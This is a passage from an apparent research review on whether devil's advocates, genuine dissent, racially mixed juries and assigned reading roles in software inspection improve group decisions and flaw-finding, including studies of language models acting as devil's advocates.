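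### Real disagreement and an advocate in the same experiment

Nemeth's participants read typed messages from people who were following a script. In Germany, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied people who could talk to each other. For *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), they put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all three members had individually favoured the same option, and in others they had split two to one. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate and some did not, which let the researchers separate the effect of real disagreement from the effect of the devil's advocate.

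The researchers measured biased information search, the tendency to look for support for an option that the group already prefers. A committee that leans towards one supplier, for example, might ask for its references and never look up complaints. Real disagreement did more to prevent this bias than a devil's advocate did. Confidence was an important part of the mechanism, presumably because people who find that everyone agrees with them see less need to look for contrary evidence. The study had 67 groups, or about 17 for each combination of conditions if the researchers divided them evenly, so a modest benefit from the advocate would have been hard to detect.

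Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) reviewed their experiments with groups of two to seven people and found that devil's advocacy reduced the bias compared with no dissent, but less than real disagreement did.

Assigned devil's advocates and genuine dissenters can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied escalation, the habit of putting more money into a failing course of action. Participants first decided alone how to divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed, and in some groups one member played devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, the tendency to escalate fell in groups that had both real disagreement and an advocate. This may be because people who disagree at the start soon give way for the sake of harmony, and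 a formal role keeps the argument open for longer. An organisation that already has dissenters may still gain from appointing an advocate.

### When nobody starts with the right answer

Groups that disagree might do better only because they are more likely to include someone who is right. To rule this out, *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) included groups whose members disagreed but were all wrong.

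Researchers have compared assigned devil's advocates with genuine dissenters using a hidden profile, a puzzle in which the best choice becomes clear only when people combine facts that each of them holds alone. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in 1985. In their experiment, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did so when the facts were scattered. Stasser and Titus had expected groups with divided opinions to do better than groups whose information pointed everyone to the same wrong option, but 12% of the divided groups succeeded, against 24% of the others.

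In the 2006 experiment, students had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad. But each student saw only part of the file, in which C had three good and three bad points while every rival had four good and two bad. In pretests, 87% of people with the full file picked C, compared with 11% of those with a partial one. Each student memorised the information and chose a candidate alone. The experimenters then used these choices to form groups of three, and told each group that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member knew something the others did not.

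| Group before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All prefer the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagree, and all are wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagree, and one is right | 42 | 62% |
| Every member has the full file | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong, which supports Nemeth's view that dissenters improve other people's thinking whether or not they are correct. This result is fragile, because the difference between 7% and 26% would not have been statistically significant if one more of the agreeing groups had succeeded. Having someone who was right made a larger difference, but the experimenters could not assign that role at random. They had to use the few students who had picked C from a partial file, and these students may have been better at the task in other ways.

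Disagreeing groups talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for agreeing groups. One agreeing group exchanged no facts because its members stated their preferences and stopped. The lone member in a two-to-one split did not contribute noticeably more information than the other two, so disagreement seems to have made everyone work harder. About 43% of groups succeeded whether they split two to one or three ways.

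Every group with scattered facts held the same information between its members, and disagreement changed how much of it they voiced and discussed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a dissenter notices things that nobody else in the group knows, which is a large part of the case for recruiting reviewers with different backgrounds.

An appointed critic can also draw out scattered facts. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, used a murder mystery designed by Stasser, in which groups must combine clues to identify the culprit. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the case freely, but they also had more personal friction. According to Roberto (2012), in *Devil's Advocates*, the advocates were told to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage people to think differently, which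 is a broader task than arguing for the opposite conclusion. The researchers did not watch the advocates at work, so they could not tell which of these activities helped. Waddell and colleagues also warn that the benefit may shrink when the scattered facts are harder to piece together.

### Why the two bodies of research seem to conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the baseline. The planning researchers compared a devil's advocate with an expert's plan or with consensus, while Nemeth compared one with a genuine dissenter. A devil's advocate can be better than an expert's plan or consensus but worse than a genuine dissenter. The German experiments, which included groups with real disagreement and groups without dissent, fit this pattern.

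The experiments also differed in what the advocates contributed. In the planning experiments, the critique contained analysis that the comparison groups might never have seen, whereas Nemeth gave all the participants who faced dissent the same arguments and varied only why someone was making them. Her results show that people respond less to an appointed speaker, but a well-researched critique could still be useful, because a good point about a company's debts remains good even if the group discounts the person making it. Fjermestad also found that results depended on whether participants took an active or passive part in the procedure. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that formal techniques may help partly because they structure the discussion.

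Finally, Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, while the planning and hidden-profile studies judged the quality of decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that more creative solutions are not necessarily better. Nemeth's measure may be more relevant to a panel that has to list the faults in a system, because the panel needs many different ideas rather than one correct choice. But counting solutions to a management problem is still different from counting real flaws.

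### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model seems well suited to playing devil's advocate, since it has no standing in the group to lose. But it is also an extreme case of Nemeth's role-player, because everyone knows its operator told it to object.

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested a devil's advocate in groups predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group received a recommendation from a separate prediction model, which the researchers had deliberately trained on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier offences. The model was right 66% of the time overall but only 48% of the time for those defendants. The devil's advocate ran on GPT-3.5, a much weaker language model than current ones. Depending on the version, it challenged either the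 prediction model or the group's majority, and either asked questions at the start or took part throughout.

A devil's advocate that kept arguing against the prediction model helped groups judge when to follow its advice. The improvement came mainly on the kinds of defendant the model had been trained on, not on the Black defendants for whom it performed poorly. An advocate that challenged the group's majority had no significant effect. The groups that performed best also gave the lowest ratings to their own decisions and teamwork, so a manager who relied on participants' feedback might well drop the more effective advocate.

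Other researchers have used language models to support people who already disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said of a discussion with an AI advocate, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another doubted the extra effort was worthwhile if the decision came out the same. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) similarly reports that members of the minority felt less isolated when a model posted its own counterarguments to the majority view.

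The same researchers tried a second design, in which people in the minority wrote to the model privately and it passed on their views in its own words. This hid who had objected, in order to protect them. But the majority dismissed the messages as coming from a machine, and the people behind them felt ignored. Nemeth had shown that a role-player's arguments carry less weight than a believer's, and in this design even sincere objections lost weight because they looked artificial.

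*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested whether a model could draw out scattered facts in 138 three-person groups working on a hiring puzzle. The model, which did not know the right answer, summarised the discussion, nudged quiet members and played devil's advocate. When it addressed the whole group, people disclosed significantly more information about the best candidate. Because the model did all three jobs, the result can't be credited to devil's advocacy alone. In a similar puzzle with 281 groups, reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), an AI facilitator increased information sharing, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final decision.

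### What follows for demographic diversity

Researchers studying dissent formed groups by opinion, or scripted the opinions, and did not vary race or gender. Supporters of diverse panels sometimes cite this research as evidence, but the results support demographic diversity only where it brings disagreement, because what they favour is recruiting people who disagree.

Nemeth distinguishes demographic diversity from diversity of opinion in her interview with Schlitz. She says American presidents appoint cabinets of men and women of several races but choose them for loyalty and similar ideology. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite earlier reviewers who concluded that diversity in personality, training or professional background helps decisions mainly when it leads to disagreement. In their own experiment, they found no reliable effect of age or gender on the main results. This is weak evidence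 against the value of demographic diversity, because the participants were all students at one university and the researchers did not set out to compare mixed groups with uniform ones.

Selecting reviewers by a trait that only partly predicts opinion can still make a panel more likely to include someone who doubts the plan. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10% of an organisation's usual reviewers doubt a plan, compared with 30% of people from a group it rarely recruits. A panel of three usual reviewers has a 27% chance of including at least one doubter (1 − 0.9³). Replacing one of them with someone from the other group raises the chance to 43% (1 − 0.9² × 0.7). If the organisation instead asks people privately what they think before choosing the panel, it can make sure to include a doubter, whatever their background.

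Asking beforehand takes little effort, and the German researchers did roughly that. But it works best when there is already a plan to support or oppose. In an open-ended search for faults, people may not know that they disagree until they see the system fail. For instance, the disability claimant who spotted the council chatbot's mistake may have had no opinion of the chatbot beforehand.

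## Racial composition and what juries notice and decide

The experiments on dissent grouped people by opinion. To test whether demographic composition itself matters, researchers have to keep the task the same and vary who is in the group, as they can with mock juries. A jury reviews a case that someone else has built. Jurors can overlook facts, get them wrong or miss a gap in the evidence, and researchers can count each of these errors from a recording.

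In *Peters v. Kiff*, a 1972 case about the exclusion of Black jurors, US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that excluding any large group deprives a jury of "a perspective on human events that may have unsuspected importance". He thought the benefit of including the group came from what its members know, and he did not assume that they would all vote the same way. Samuel Sommers, a psychologist at Tufts University, thought the benefit might also come from a change in how the other jurors behave.

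### One trial, 29 juries

*On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (Sommers, 2006) reports an experiment that recruited 200 people in one Michigan county, most of them while they were on jury duty. Of these, 174 deliberated in 29 juries of six. Fourteen juries were all White, and fifteen had four White and two Black members. Sommers wanted more than one Black member on each mixed jury because a person who is alone in a minority often stays quiet or gives in, and his agreement with the court did not allow him to recruit more than two per jury.

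The jurors watched a 30-minute summary of a real trial in which prosecutors accused a Black man of sexually assaulting White victims. Neither of the two victims who testified could identify the attacker's face, though one described a scar like the defendant's. Hair and semen from the scene were consistent with his but not a definite match, and the defence criticised the laboratory's methods. Each juror privately wrote down a verdict, and then the jury had an hour to reach a unanimous one. Afterwards, coders checked the recordings against a list of 46 facts about the case.

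On average, mixed juries raised 30.5 of the 46 facts, while all-White juries raised 25.9. Mixed juries also made fewer factual errors (4.14 versus 7.28) and left fewer uncorrected (1.36 versus 2.43). All three differences were statistically significant.

On average, both kinds of jury left about a third of their errors uncorrected (1.36 of 4.14 for mixed juries and 2.43 of 7.28 for the others). These averages don't support Sommers's statement that mixed juries were more likely to correct an error. Mixed juries finished with fewer mistakes because they made fewer to begin with. This matters for review panels, whose main job is to catch other people's mistakes.

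Mixed juries also talked for longer, 51 minutes against 38, which could explain the extra facts. The all-White juries raised slightly more facts per minute. But the extra time can't explain why mixed juries made fewer errors, since talking for longer gives people more chances to get something wrong.

Disagreement doesn't explain the mixed juries' longer discussions either. Groups in the German hidden-profile experiment talked longer when their members disagreed, but in Sommers's study the all-White juries were more divided. About half of their members privately favoured conviction, compared with 31% in mixed juries. The difference in discussion length wasn't statistically significant on its own, but it became significant once Sommers controlled for how evenly each jury was split.

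### Where the extra facts came from

The coders also recorded who first raised each fact. White members of mixed juries raised 5.27 facts each and Black members 4.70, while White members of all-White juries raised 4.32. Mixed juries therefore raised about 4.6 more facts in total. Replacing two White jurors with two Black jurors would have added 2 × (4.70 − 4.32), or about 0.8 facts, if the other four had still raised 4.32 each. The remaining 4 × (5.27 − 4.32), or 3.8 facts, came from those four White jurors raising more than White jurors did in all-White juries.

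The same calculation works for Sommers's other counts:

| Average per jury | All-White | Mixed | Change from White jurors | Change from Black jurors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case facts raised | 25.9 | 30.5 | +3.8 | +0.8 |
| Factual errors | 7.3 | 4.1 | −1.9 | −1.2 |
| Missing evidence mentioned | 1.1 | 1.9 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Race-related topics raised | 2.1 | 3.8 | +0.8 | +0.9 |

(The last two columns use rounded rates per person, so they don't always add up exactly.)

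Marshall's argument fits the last row best. Two Black jurors supplied slightly more than half of the additional race-related topics, such as the reliability of eyewitnesses who identify someone of another race. They also had a low error rate. The count may understate their contribution to the case facts, because only the first person to mention a fact got credit for it, even if another juror was about to raise it.

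The all-White and mixed juries also responded differently when someone mentioned racism. It came up in five all-White juries, and in all five someone objected that it was irrelevant. Someone objected in only two of the nine mixed juries where it came up. When a man in one all-White jury began to remark that the judge and prosecutor were both White, another juror told him, "Don't do that. Don't go there," before anyone had considered whether it mattered.

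### How a mixed jury changes its White members

Before anyone had discussed the case, 33.8% of White jurors in mixed groups wanted to convict in their private verdicts, compared with 50.5% of White jurors in all-White groups. Among Black jurors, the figure was 23.3%. The participants could see each other from the start but had not yet exchanged any information, so the White jurors can't have learned anything new about the case from the Black jurors.

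Other researchers had already suggested that diversity changes how the majority behaves. Valerie Hans and Neil Vidmar wrote in 1982 that minority jurors might inhibit others from expressing prejudice. In 1995, Norbert Kerr and colleagues found that merely expecting to serve on a racially mixed jury could influence people's judgements. In a study published in 2004, Anthony Antonio and colleagues had White students discuss child labour or the death penalty in small groups, some of which included a Black student working for the researchers. White students in the mixed groups wrote essays with more complex reasoning than those in all-White groups.

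Sommers thinks sitting with Black jurors reminded White jurors to guard against prejudice, which made them examine the evidence more carefully. They may also have expected to justify themselves to a more varied audience. But he did not measure motives, and he accepts that a general wish to fit in or be liked could produce the same results. He also warns that trying hard to be fair doesn't guarantee accuracy, because people sometimes overcorrect.

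The experiment also tested whether prompting jurors to think about racism had effects similar to changing a jury's racial composition. Before the trial, half of the juries answered written questions about racism, such as how a suspect's race affects treatment by the police, and the rest answered questions about violent crime. The questions about racism reduced the share of jurors who privately voted guilty, from 47% to 34%. But they had no reliable effect on what the juries said, whereas racial composition affected both private votes and discussion. This is only weak evidence against assigned perspectives, because nobody told the jurors to look for anything. An instruction to check each piece of evidence for racial bias might have had more effect.

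The experiment was small. Each average comes from 14 or 15 juries, and several of the differences only just reached statistical significance. The coders did not know what Sommers expected to find, but they could see which juries were mixed, and this may have influenced their counts. Only one jury convicted, an all-White one, so Sommers could not compare verdicts. The case involved a Black defendant and White victims, which gave White jurors an obvious reason to worry about prejudice. There were no all-Black juries, so we can't tell from the results whether the benefit came from having Black members or from being mixed.

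### Later mock-jury experiments

Peter-Hagene (2019), in *Jurors' cognitive depletion and performance during jury deliberation*, varied the race of the defendant and the racial makeup of the jury. Each six-person jury included two people working with the researcher, who were either both White or both Black, and the real participants were all White. Jurors in the mixed juries discussed more case facts than those in the all-White juries when the defendant was Black, but the difference was not statistically significant when he was White.

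This suggests that the benefit depends on the subject under discussion. The study also found, as Sommers could not have, that all-White juries discussed fewer facts when judging a Black defendant than a White one. The mixed juries therefore seem to have been making up for a lapse rather than reaching an unusually high standard. Jurors in mixed groups were more mentally tired afterwards, though this was unrelated to how well they had deliberated.

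Peter-Hagene did not replicate Sommers's finding about private verdicts. Her jurors were less likely to convict the Black defendant than the White one, both before and after deliberating, whatever the composition of the jury. This does not refute Sommers, because White jurors who already lean towards a Black defendant have little room to become more lenient. But jurors' thoroughness can evidently change without a change in their verdict preferences.

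Amanda Bergold and Margaret Kovera looked at the quality of reasoning as well as the number of facts. Bergold describes their two studies, published in 2022, in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. In the first, 433 Black and White members of the public watched a mock trial and deliberated in juries of four to seven. Some saw a strong case against the defendant and others a weak one. The researchers rated every statement, counting it as basic if it repeated that the defendant "resisted going out", for example, and as advanced if it pointed out a discrepancy in the defence attorney's account. Diverse juries discussed the evidence at a more advanced level.

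Diverse juries did not reach better verdicts. A jury that evaluates evidence well should convict more often when the case is strong, and diverse juries were no better at this than the others. They had little room to improve, because all the juries reached verdicts in line with the strength of the evidence. A case with a subtler weakness would have been a harder and more useful test.

*Diversity's Impact on the Quality of Deliberations* (Bergold, 2017), the dissertation on which the paper is based, reports that jurors from the minority group also made more and better contributions in diverse juries than in non-diverse ones. If so, diversity improves everyone's contributions, and the benefit doesn't come only from White people trying not to look prejudiced.

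In the second study, researchers had 329 students play a game that gave some of them more Monopoly money and power than others, then put them into juries that either mixed the two kinds of player or kept them apart. The mixed juries again reasoned at a higher level. The game taught players nothing about crime or the police, so differences in life experience can't explain this result. People may prepare their arguments better when they expect their listeners to be different from them.

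Two other studies had contrary results. *Racial diversity and group decision‐making in a mock jury experiment* (Hakstian, Evett and colleagues, 2022) used a design close to Sommers's with a civil case, in which a customer sued a shop for discrimination. Fifteen juries had two Black members, and fifteen had only White members or a mix of White and Latino members. Juries with Black members did not deliberate for longer or consider more facts, but they were more likely to find in the customer's favour and awarded more money.

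In Sommers's experiment, mixed juries had fuller discussions than all-White ones even though his questions about racism had put people on their guard. This weakens the explanation that Black jurors' presence added nothing here because a lawsuit about race had already put everyone on their guard. The Latino jurors may have narrowed the difference between the two sets of groups, or the effect on thoroughness may be smaller than it appeared in Sommers's 29 juries.

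Woo and Levinson, in *Diversity, Dialogue, and Deliberation* (2017), examined age and gender instead of race. They recorded 32 shadow juries across 19 real criminal trials in South Korea. Each shadow jury watched a trial and deliberated in parallel with the official jury. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, juries with a greater mix of ages and genders deliberated less well. Woo and Levinson measured this by counting remarks that cited evidence, responded to someone else's argument or used logic. Juries whose members spoke for more equal amounts of time deliberated better.

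The result is hard to interpret because the jurors were not randomly assigned to groups. Some juries consisted of volunteers, many of them students, including law students. These volunteers were closer in age and also made more of the remarks the researchers were counting. The researchers recognised this and argued that the volunteers had to be considered separately. The study is a useful warning against assuming that Sommers's results apply to every demographic trait or country, but it can't establish that mixing ages makes a jury worse.

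### Chance and conviction rates in Florida

Researchers usually can't choose the jurors in real trials, and the selection isn't purely random either. The lawyers for each side can remove a limited number of people from the jury pool without giving a reason, which is called a peremptory challenge. American law forbids lawyers to do this because of race, but many studies suggest that they do. Simply comparing juries with and without Black members can mislead, because lawyers may have tried harder to remove jurors by race in some kinds of case than in others.

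*The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2010; later published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2012) avoided this problem by looking at the jury pool rather than the jury. It used records of felony trials in two Florida counties over periods of five and a half and ten years. Each pool had about 27 people, of whom six or seven ended up on the jury. Fewer than 5% of eligible jurors in these counties were Black, so in 36% of trials the pool had no Black members, just because of who was summoned that day.

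The method works only if chance decided the pool's composition. If prosecutors could save their strongest cases against Black defendants for days with all-White pools, for example, the comparison would fail. The researchers checked and found that the pool's composition was unrelated to the charges or the defendant's characteristics. Trials with and without Black people in the pool should therefore be alike in other respects, much as they would be in a randomized experiment.

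| Jury pool | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| No Black members | 81% | 66% |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% |

Juries drawn from all-White pools convicted Black defendants more often than White defendants, by 16 percentage points according to Anwar and colleagues. (The rounded rates in the table differ by 15.) When the pool included at least one Black person, the gap disappeared. The pattern was the same in both counties. Much of the change came from a seven-point rise in the conviction rate for White defendants; the rate for Black defendants fell by ten points.

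The table can't show that Black jurors persuaded the others in the jury room. Black and White members of a pool were about equally likely to end up on the jury, so if a pool of 27 has one Black member, that person has only about a one-in-four chance of serving. In many of the trials in the second row, the jury must therefore have had no Black members.

Anwar and colleagues explain how a Black member of the jury pool can affect a verdict without serving on the jury. Suppose a prosecutor has six challenges and uses one on a Black member of the pool who seems likely to acquit. The prosecutor then has one fewer to use on a White person who also seems likely to acquit, and that person may end up on the jury. If so, the jury is still all White but more lenient than it would otherwise have been. Lawyers may also argue a case differently when there is a Black juror.

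The researchers tried to separate these explanations by estimating the effect of the seated jury in two ways. The estimate that used only chance variation in the jury pool was about two and a half times as large as the one from a simple comparison of juries. The gap could mean that lawyers' choices distort the simple comparison, or that Black members of the pool influence trials even when they don't serve. The researchers think the evidence favours the second explanation. Either way, the effect on verdicts is real and large, but the study shows little about whether mixed juries discuss the evidence more thoroughly.

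The study also does not show which verdicts were right, because the researchers could not observe how strong the evidence was in each case. If it was equally strong against Black and White defendants, juries from all-White pools were convicting Black defendants on weaker evidence than they required for White defendants. Even then, the White conviction rate may have changed because juries from all-White pools acquitted guilty White defendants or because juries from mixed pools convicted innocent ones.

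### Minds and verdicts in Phoenix

*The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues, 2024) analyses the largest experiment on racial composition, in which 449 six-person mock juries (2,694 people) deliberated without lawyers. Another team had assembled the juries in Phoenix, Arizona, around 2000 to study punitive damages, the extra money that a court orders a company to pay as punishment. Each jury discussed one of 15 cases adapted from real lawsuits, such as one in which a small child was burned when his pyjamas caught fire.

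Each person privately recorded what they thought the right punishment was before joining a randomly chosen jury. Some juries set a sum in dollars and others a score from 0 to 8, and all had to agree unanimously. Everyone then gave another private view, on the scale their jury had not yet used, and the juries deliberated again. About 85% of the participants were White. The other groups were too small to study separately, so the researchers combined Hispanic, Black and other minority participants as people of colour.

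At the outset, people of colour wanted to punish the companies by about $2 million more than other jurors did. If they were influencing their juries, both opinions and verdicts should therefore have become harsher as their numbers grew.

Jurors' opinions varied with the racial composition of their jury, among White jurors as well as jurors of colour. But the research team's own summary, JOP Blog's *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?*, reports that juries with more people of colour chose punishments no harsher or more lenient than all-White juries did. This was partly because people of colour were outnumbered, but they also had less influence than White jurors in the same position. Jurors whose views were far from the rest of the jury's had trouble changing the verdict, and this disadvantage was about 50% larger for jurors of colour.

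These results depend partly on how one counts the evidence. Six people who have just spent half an hour persuading each other influence each other's views, so their answers can't be treated as six independent pieces of evidence about the effect of diversity. Analysts normally handle this by clustering, which adjusts the margin of error for similarities within each jury. *Minds, Not Votes* (comradeS, 2026), a reanalysis written with a language model, found that a coding slip had left this adjustment out of the results on private opinions.

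With the adjustment restored, the effect on opinions remained statistically significant for juries with five White members but not for those with four. The reanalysis therefore supports the claim that composition shifted private opinions, but not that each additional person of colour shifted them further. There were far fewer juries with two people of colour than with one, so a real difference would have been hard to detect. The main contrast between private opinions and verdicts held in every check, as did the finding that dissenters of colour had less influence. The reanalysis also reproduced all 158 figures in the original paper's main tables.

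### Who speaks and who gets a response

Recordings of the same juries help explain why verdicts did not change even though jurors' opinions did. Elder, Karpowitz and Mendelberg, in *Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups* (2025), obtained transcripts for 407 of the juries and matched enough voices to individuals in 147. White members spoke about 141 more words each than members of colour. They also started speaking earlier, spoke closer to the end, and mentioned specific punishments more often. These gaps remained when the researchers compared people with similar opinions.

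Such differences could affect the outcome, because about 60% of juries settled on the punishment they had mentioned most. When a person of colour held a view close to the group's, other members discussed it about as often as they discussed a White person's. They discussed it less when it was far from the group's, but this did not happen to White people with unusual views. This pattern is especially bad for a review panel, since an unusual view is the main thing a new kind of reviewer might bring.

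A common remedy is to make sure nobody is the only member of a minority. Elder and colleagues found no clear sign that adding a second person of colour closed the gap in speaking time. Only ten of the 407 juries had three or more people of colour, so they could not tell what happens when the numbers are more equal. Sommers's mixed juries seem to have been less lopsided. Five of the fifteen chose a Black foreperson, matching the proportion of Black members. In Phoenix, by contrast, White jurors were more than twice as likely as jurors of colour to be chosen.

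In their speeches, people of colour more often used words about suffering and fairness, and White people more often used legal terms from the case materials. But a statistical search for distinct topics found only one that differed by race, the administrative tasks of the foreperson. People of colour gave different emphasis to the same facts. There is little sign that they raised whole subjects that White jurors did not, although these cases, which concerned things such as faulty brakes and escalators, gave them few openings to do so.

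There are several plausible reasons why verdicts changed with racial composition in Florida but not in Phoenix. The Florida effect may come largely from how lawyers select jurors, and the Phoenix mock juries had no lawyers. A criminal trial also has only a few possible outcomes, and one determined juror can block a conviction, whereas a jury choosing a number can accommodate a dissenter by changing it slightly or not at all. The Phoenix jurors also did not know the plaintiffs' race. In Hakstian and colleagues' study, jurors judged a claim of racial discrimination, and the verdicts did differ.

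The direction of such effects also varies. Karpowitz and colleagues mention evidence from earlier research that, when the case is strong, Black-majority juries are harsher towards Black defendants, relative to White defendants, than White-majority juries are. A juror's race is a poor guide to how they will vote in any one case.

### Thoroughness and finding flaws

Verdicts have consequences, but a changed verdict does not by itself show that a more diverse jury found an error. No one knows which Florida defendants were guilty, and there is no correct sum for punishing a pyjama manufacturer. In the discrimination case, juries with Black members reached different verdicts without considering any more facts, so their members may have weighed the same facts differently. That can be a good reason to want Black members on a jury, but it has more to do with whose judgement counts than with what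 the jury found.

Thoroughness is more relevant to other kinds of review. Sommers's mixed juries covered about 66% of the checklist and made fewer mistakes than the all-White juries, which covered about 56%. But remembering a fact from a video is easier than finding a flaw that nobody has pointed out. His closest measure of flaw-finding counted the missing evidence that jurors thought the lawyers should have presented, such as fingerprints or the testimony of a child who had witnessed the assault. Mixed juries mentioned an average of 1.87 such items and all-White juries 1.07, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

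In Sommers's experiment, most of the gain came from the white jurors, who behaved differently on mixed juries. The formula for a panel's chance of finding a flaw leaves out this effect because it gives each reviewer a fixed probability, so a recruit can help only by finding things that the others miss. A manager who credited each fact to the person who raised it would conclude that the two Black jurors had added less than one fact between them, and might decide that recruiting them had not been worthwhile. The manager would have to compare entire panels to see the whole benefit.

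An organisation can expect this benefit only where the same conditions hold. Sommers's jurors sat round a table, could see each other and knew they would have to defend their opinions. In Peter-Hagene's experiment, the clear improvement came only when the defendant was Black. Reviewers who work alone and send in written reports may never learn who their colleagues are, and a panel checking a building's wiring has no particular reason to think about prejudice. In these cases, any advantage of a more diverse panel would have to come from what its new members know.

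## Assigned reading roles in software inspection

Software inspectors usually read a document alone, then meet to compare notes. They have less reason than jurors to worry about how the rest of the group will react, so if new instructions change what they find, the instructions themselves are probably responsible. Inspection also suits experiments because researchers can plant defects in a document and count how many each reader finds, which they could not do with Israeli intelligence assessments or Florida verdicts.

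### How perspective-based reading works

Before programmers write any code, someone normally writes a requirements document, which lists what the program has to do. Inspectors check it for contradictions, omissions and errors. Most companies either leave inspectors to their own methods or give them a checklist. Perspective-based reading instead gives each inspector the role of somebody who will later rely on the document, and something to make from it:

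- The user writes a manual, or step-by-step accounts of how people would operate the system.
- The designer sketches the main parts of the program and how they fit together.
- The tester writes tests that would show whether the finished program meets each requirement.

Inspectors also answer questions as they work. *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Basili, Green and colleagues, 1996) lists these for the tester: Does the document give enough information to write a test? Would another requirement call for a similar test but the opposite result? Will the test give the right value in the right units? Could a programmer interpret the requirement differently? Does the requirement make sense, given the general description of the system?

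One of their documents describes a cash machine. Under one requirement, the bank's computer receives a card's serial number and password, checks whether the bank issued the card, and replies "valid" or "invalid". The requirement doesn't give the correct reply for a genuine card with the wrong password. Someone skimming the page might miss this, but a tester has to write down the correct reply for that case, and so must find it elsewhere in the document or report that it is missing.

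### The NASA experiment

Basili and colleagues tested the method on volunteer software developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, with 12 people in November 1994 and 14 others in June 1995. The tests used two documents describing everyday systems, a cash machine (17 pages, 29 planted defects) and a parking garage (16 pages, 27 defects), and two specifications from NASA's flight software, with 15 defects each.

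On a Monday, each developer read one document of each kind using the laboratory's usual method, which drew on a list of past problems. On Wednesday, each learned one of the three roles and used it to read the other two documents. Half the group read the cash machine document on Monday and the garage document on Wednesday, and the other half did the reverse, so a difference in difficulty between the documents could not favour either method. Two people marked every review without knowing which method the reader had used.

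The developers all worked alone. The researchers then simulated teams by combining what three developers had found, and averaged the results over every possible team. For the new method, each team had one developer in each role.

| Run and documents | One reader, usual method | One reader with a role | Three readers, usual method | Three readers with different roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, everyday | 20.6% | 24.9% | 44.3% | 52.9% |
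| 1994, NASA | 13.6% | 13.4% | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| 1995, everyday | 24.6% | 32.1% | 48.2% | 62.4% |
| 1995, NASA | 47.2% | 51.2% | 79.3% | 85.3% |

The teams' gains in 1995 were statistically significant for both kinds of document. In 1994, their gain on NASA documents was not significant, and their gain on everyday documents was significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. The researchers thought the looser threshold reasonable for so small a run. For individuals, only the 1995 gain on everyday documents was significant. The researchers had treated the 1994 run as a pilot. For the 1995 run, they shortened the NASA documents, added practice sessions and moved the developers from their own desks, where the phone kept ringing, to a classroom.

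The main weakness is that all the developers used the usual method first and an assigned role second. By Wednesday they had already spent a day hunting for planted defects and may have got better at it. The lack of feedback on their scores would have limited what they learned, but no group repeated the usual method on Wednesday to measure the effect of practice. The timetable may also have favored the new method on the everyday documents, which developers read at the end of the day on Monday, when they may have been tired, but earlier in the day on Wednesday.

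Basili and colleagues chose this order partly because they thought that people who had learned a role would find it hard to go back to reading without one. They also had few volunteers, each of whom cost over $1,000 in working time, and wanted to offer all of them some training in return.

### Trials that changed the order

Two German experiments dealt with the order problem by having half the participants use roles first and the other half use a checklist first. One of them, *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection* (Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues, 1999), tested 18 people taking a software course, most of whom had worked as programmers. They inspected design diagrams for an online quiz, which contained 21 known defects, and for a shop's sales system, which contained 19.

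Three-person teams found 58% of the defects when their members read as a designer, a tester and an implementer (the person who would write the code). Teams using a checklist found 43%. The difference was statistically significant, although the 18 participants formed only six teams. The researchers wrote the checklist themselves because they could find none for diagrams of this kind, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

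Teams also spent less time per defect with roles, averaging 56 minutes of work on reading and meetings, compared with 132 with a checklist. Reading alone took 43 minutes per defect with roles and 85 with a checklist. Multiplying these reading times by the share of defects found suggests that people with roles spent about a third less time reading in total. The researchers had expected them to spend at least as long, since they had more to do. Extra time therefore can't explain the improvement, though closer attention still could.

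Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, ran the larger experiment at Bosch Telecom, a German maker of telephone equipment. They trained 60 professional developers in three rounds of 20, and the developers inspected real program code in pairs. One read as a tester and the other as a code analyst, who writes down what each part of the program does and compares that with the specification. Pairs found more defects with roles than with a 27-question checklist, and spent less time per defect.

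The company had a strong incentive to act on what inspectors reported, because finding and fixing a defect once engineers were testing the assembled system cost an estimated 5,000 Deutschmarks. The document's author normally corrects the defects at the end of an inspection, and few authors want to defend a variable with the wrong value. It is much harder to get people to act on a reviewer's finding when it is a matter of judgement or when acting on it means cancelling a project.

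These trials make it unlikely that practice explains the whole benefit, but they changed two things at once. People with roles looked for different things than their teammates did, and they also had to produce something, such as a set of tests. People with a checklist only had to answer questions and tick boxes.

### More careful readers or more different ones

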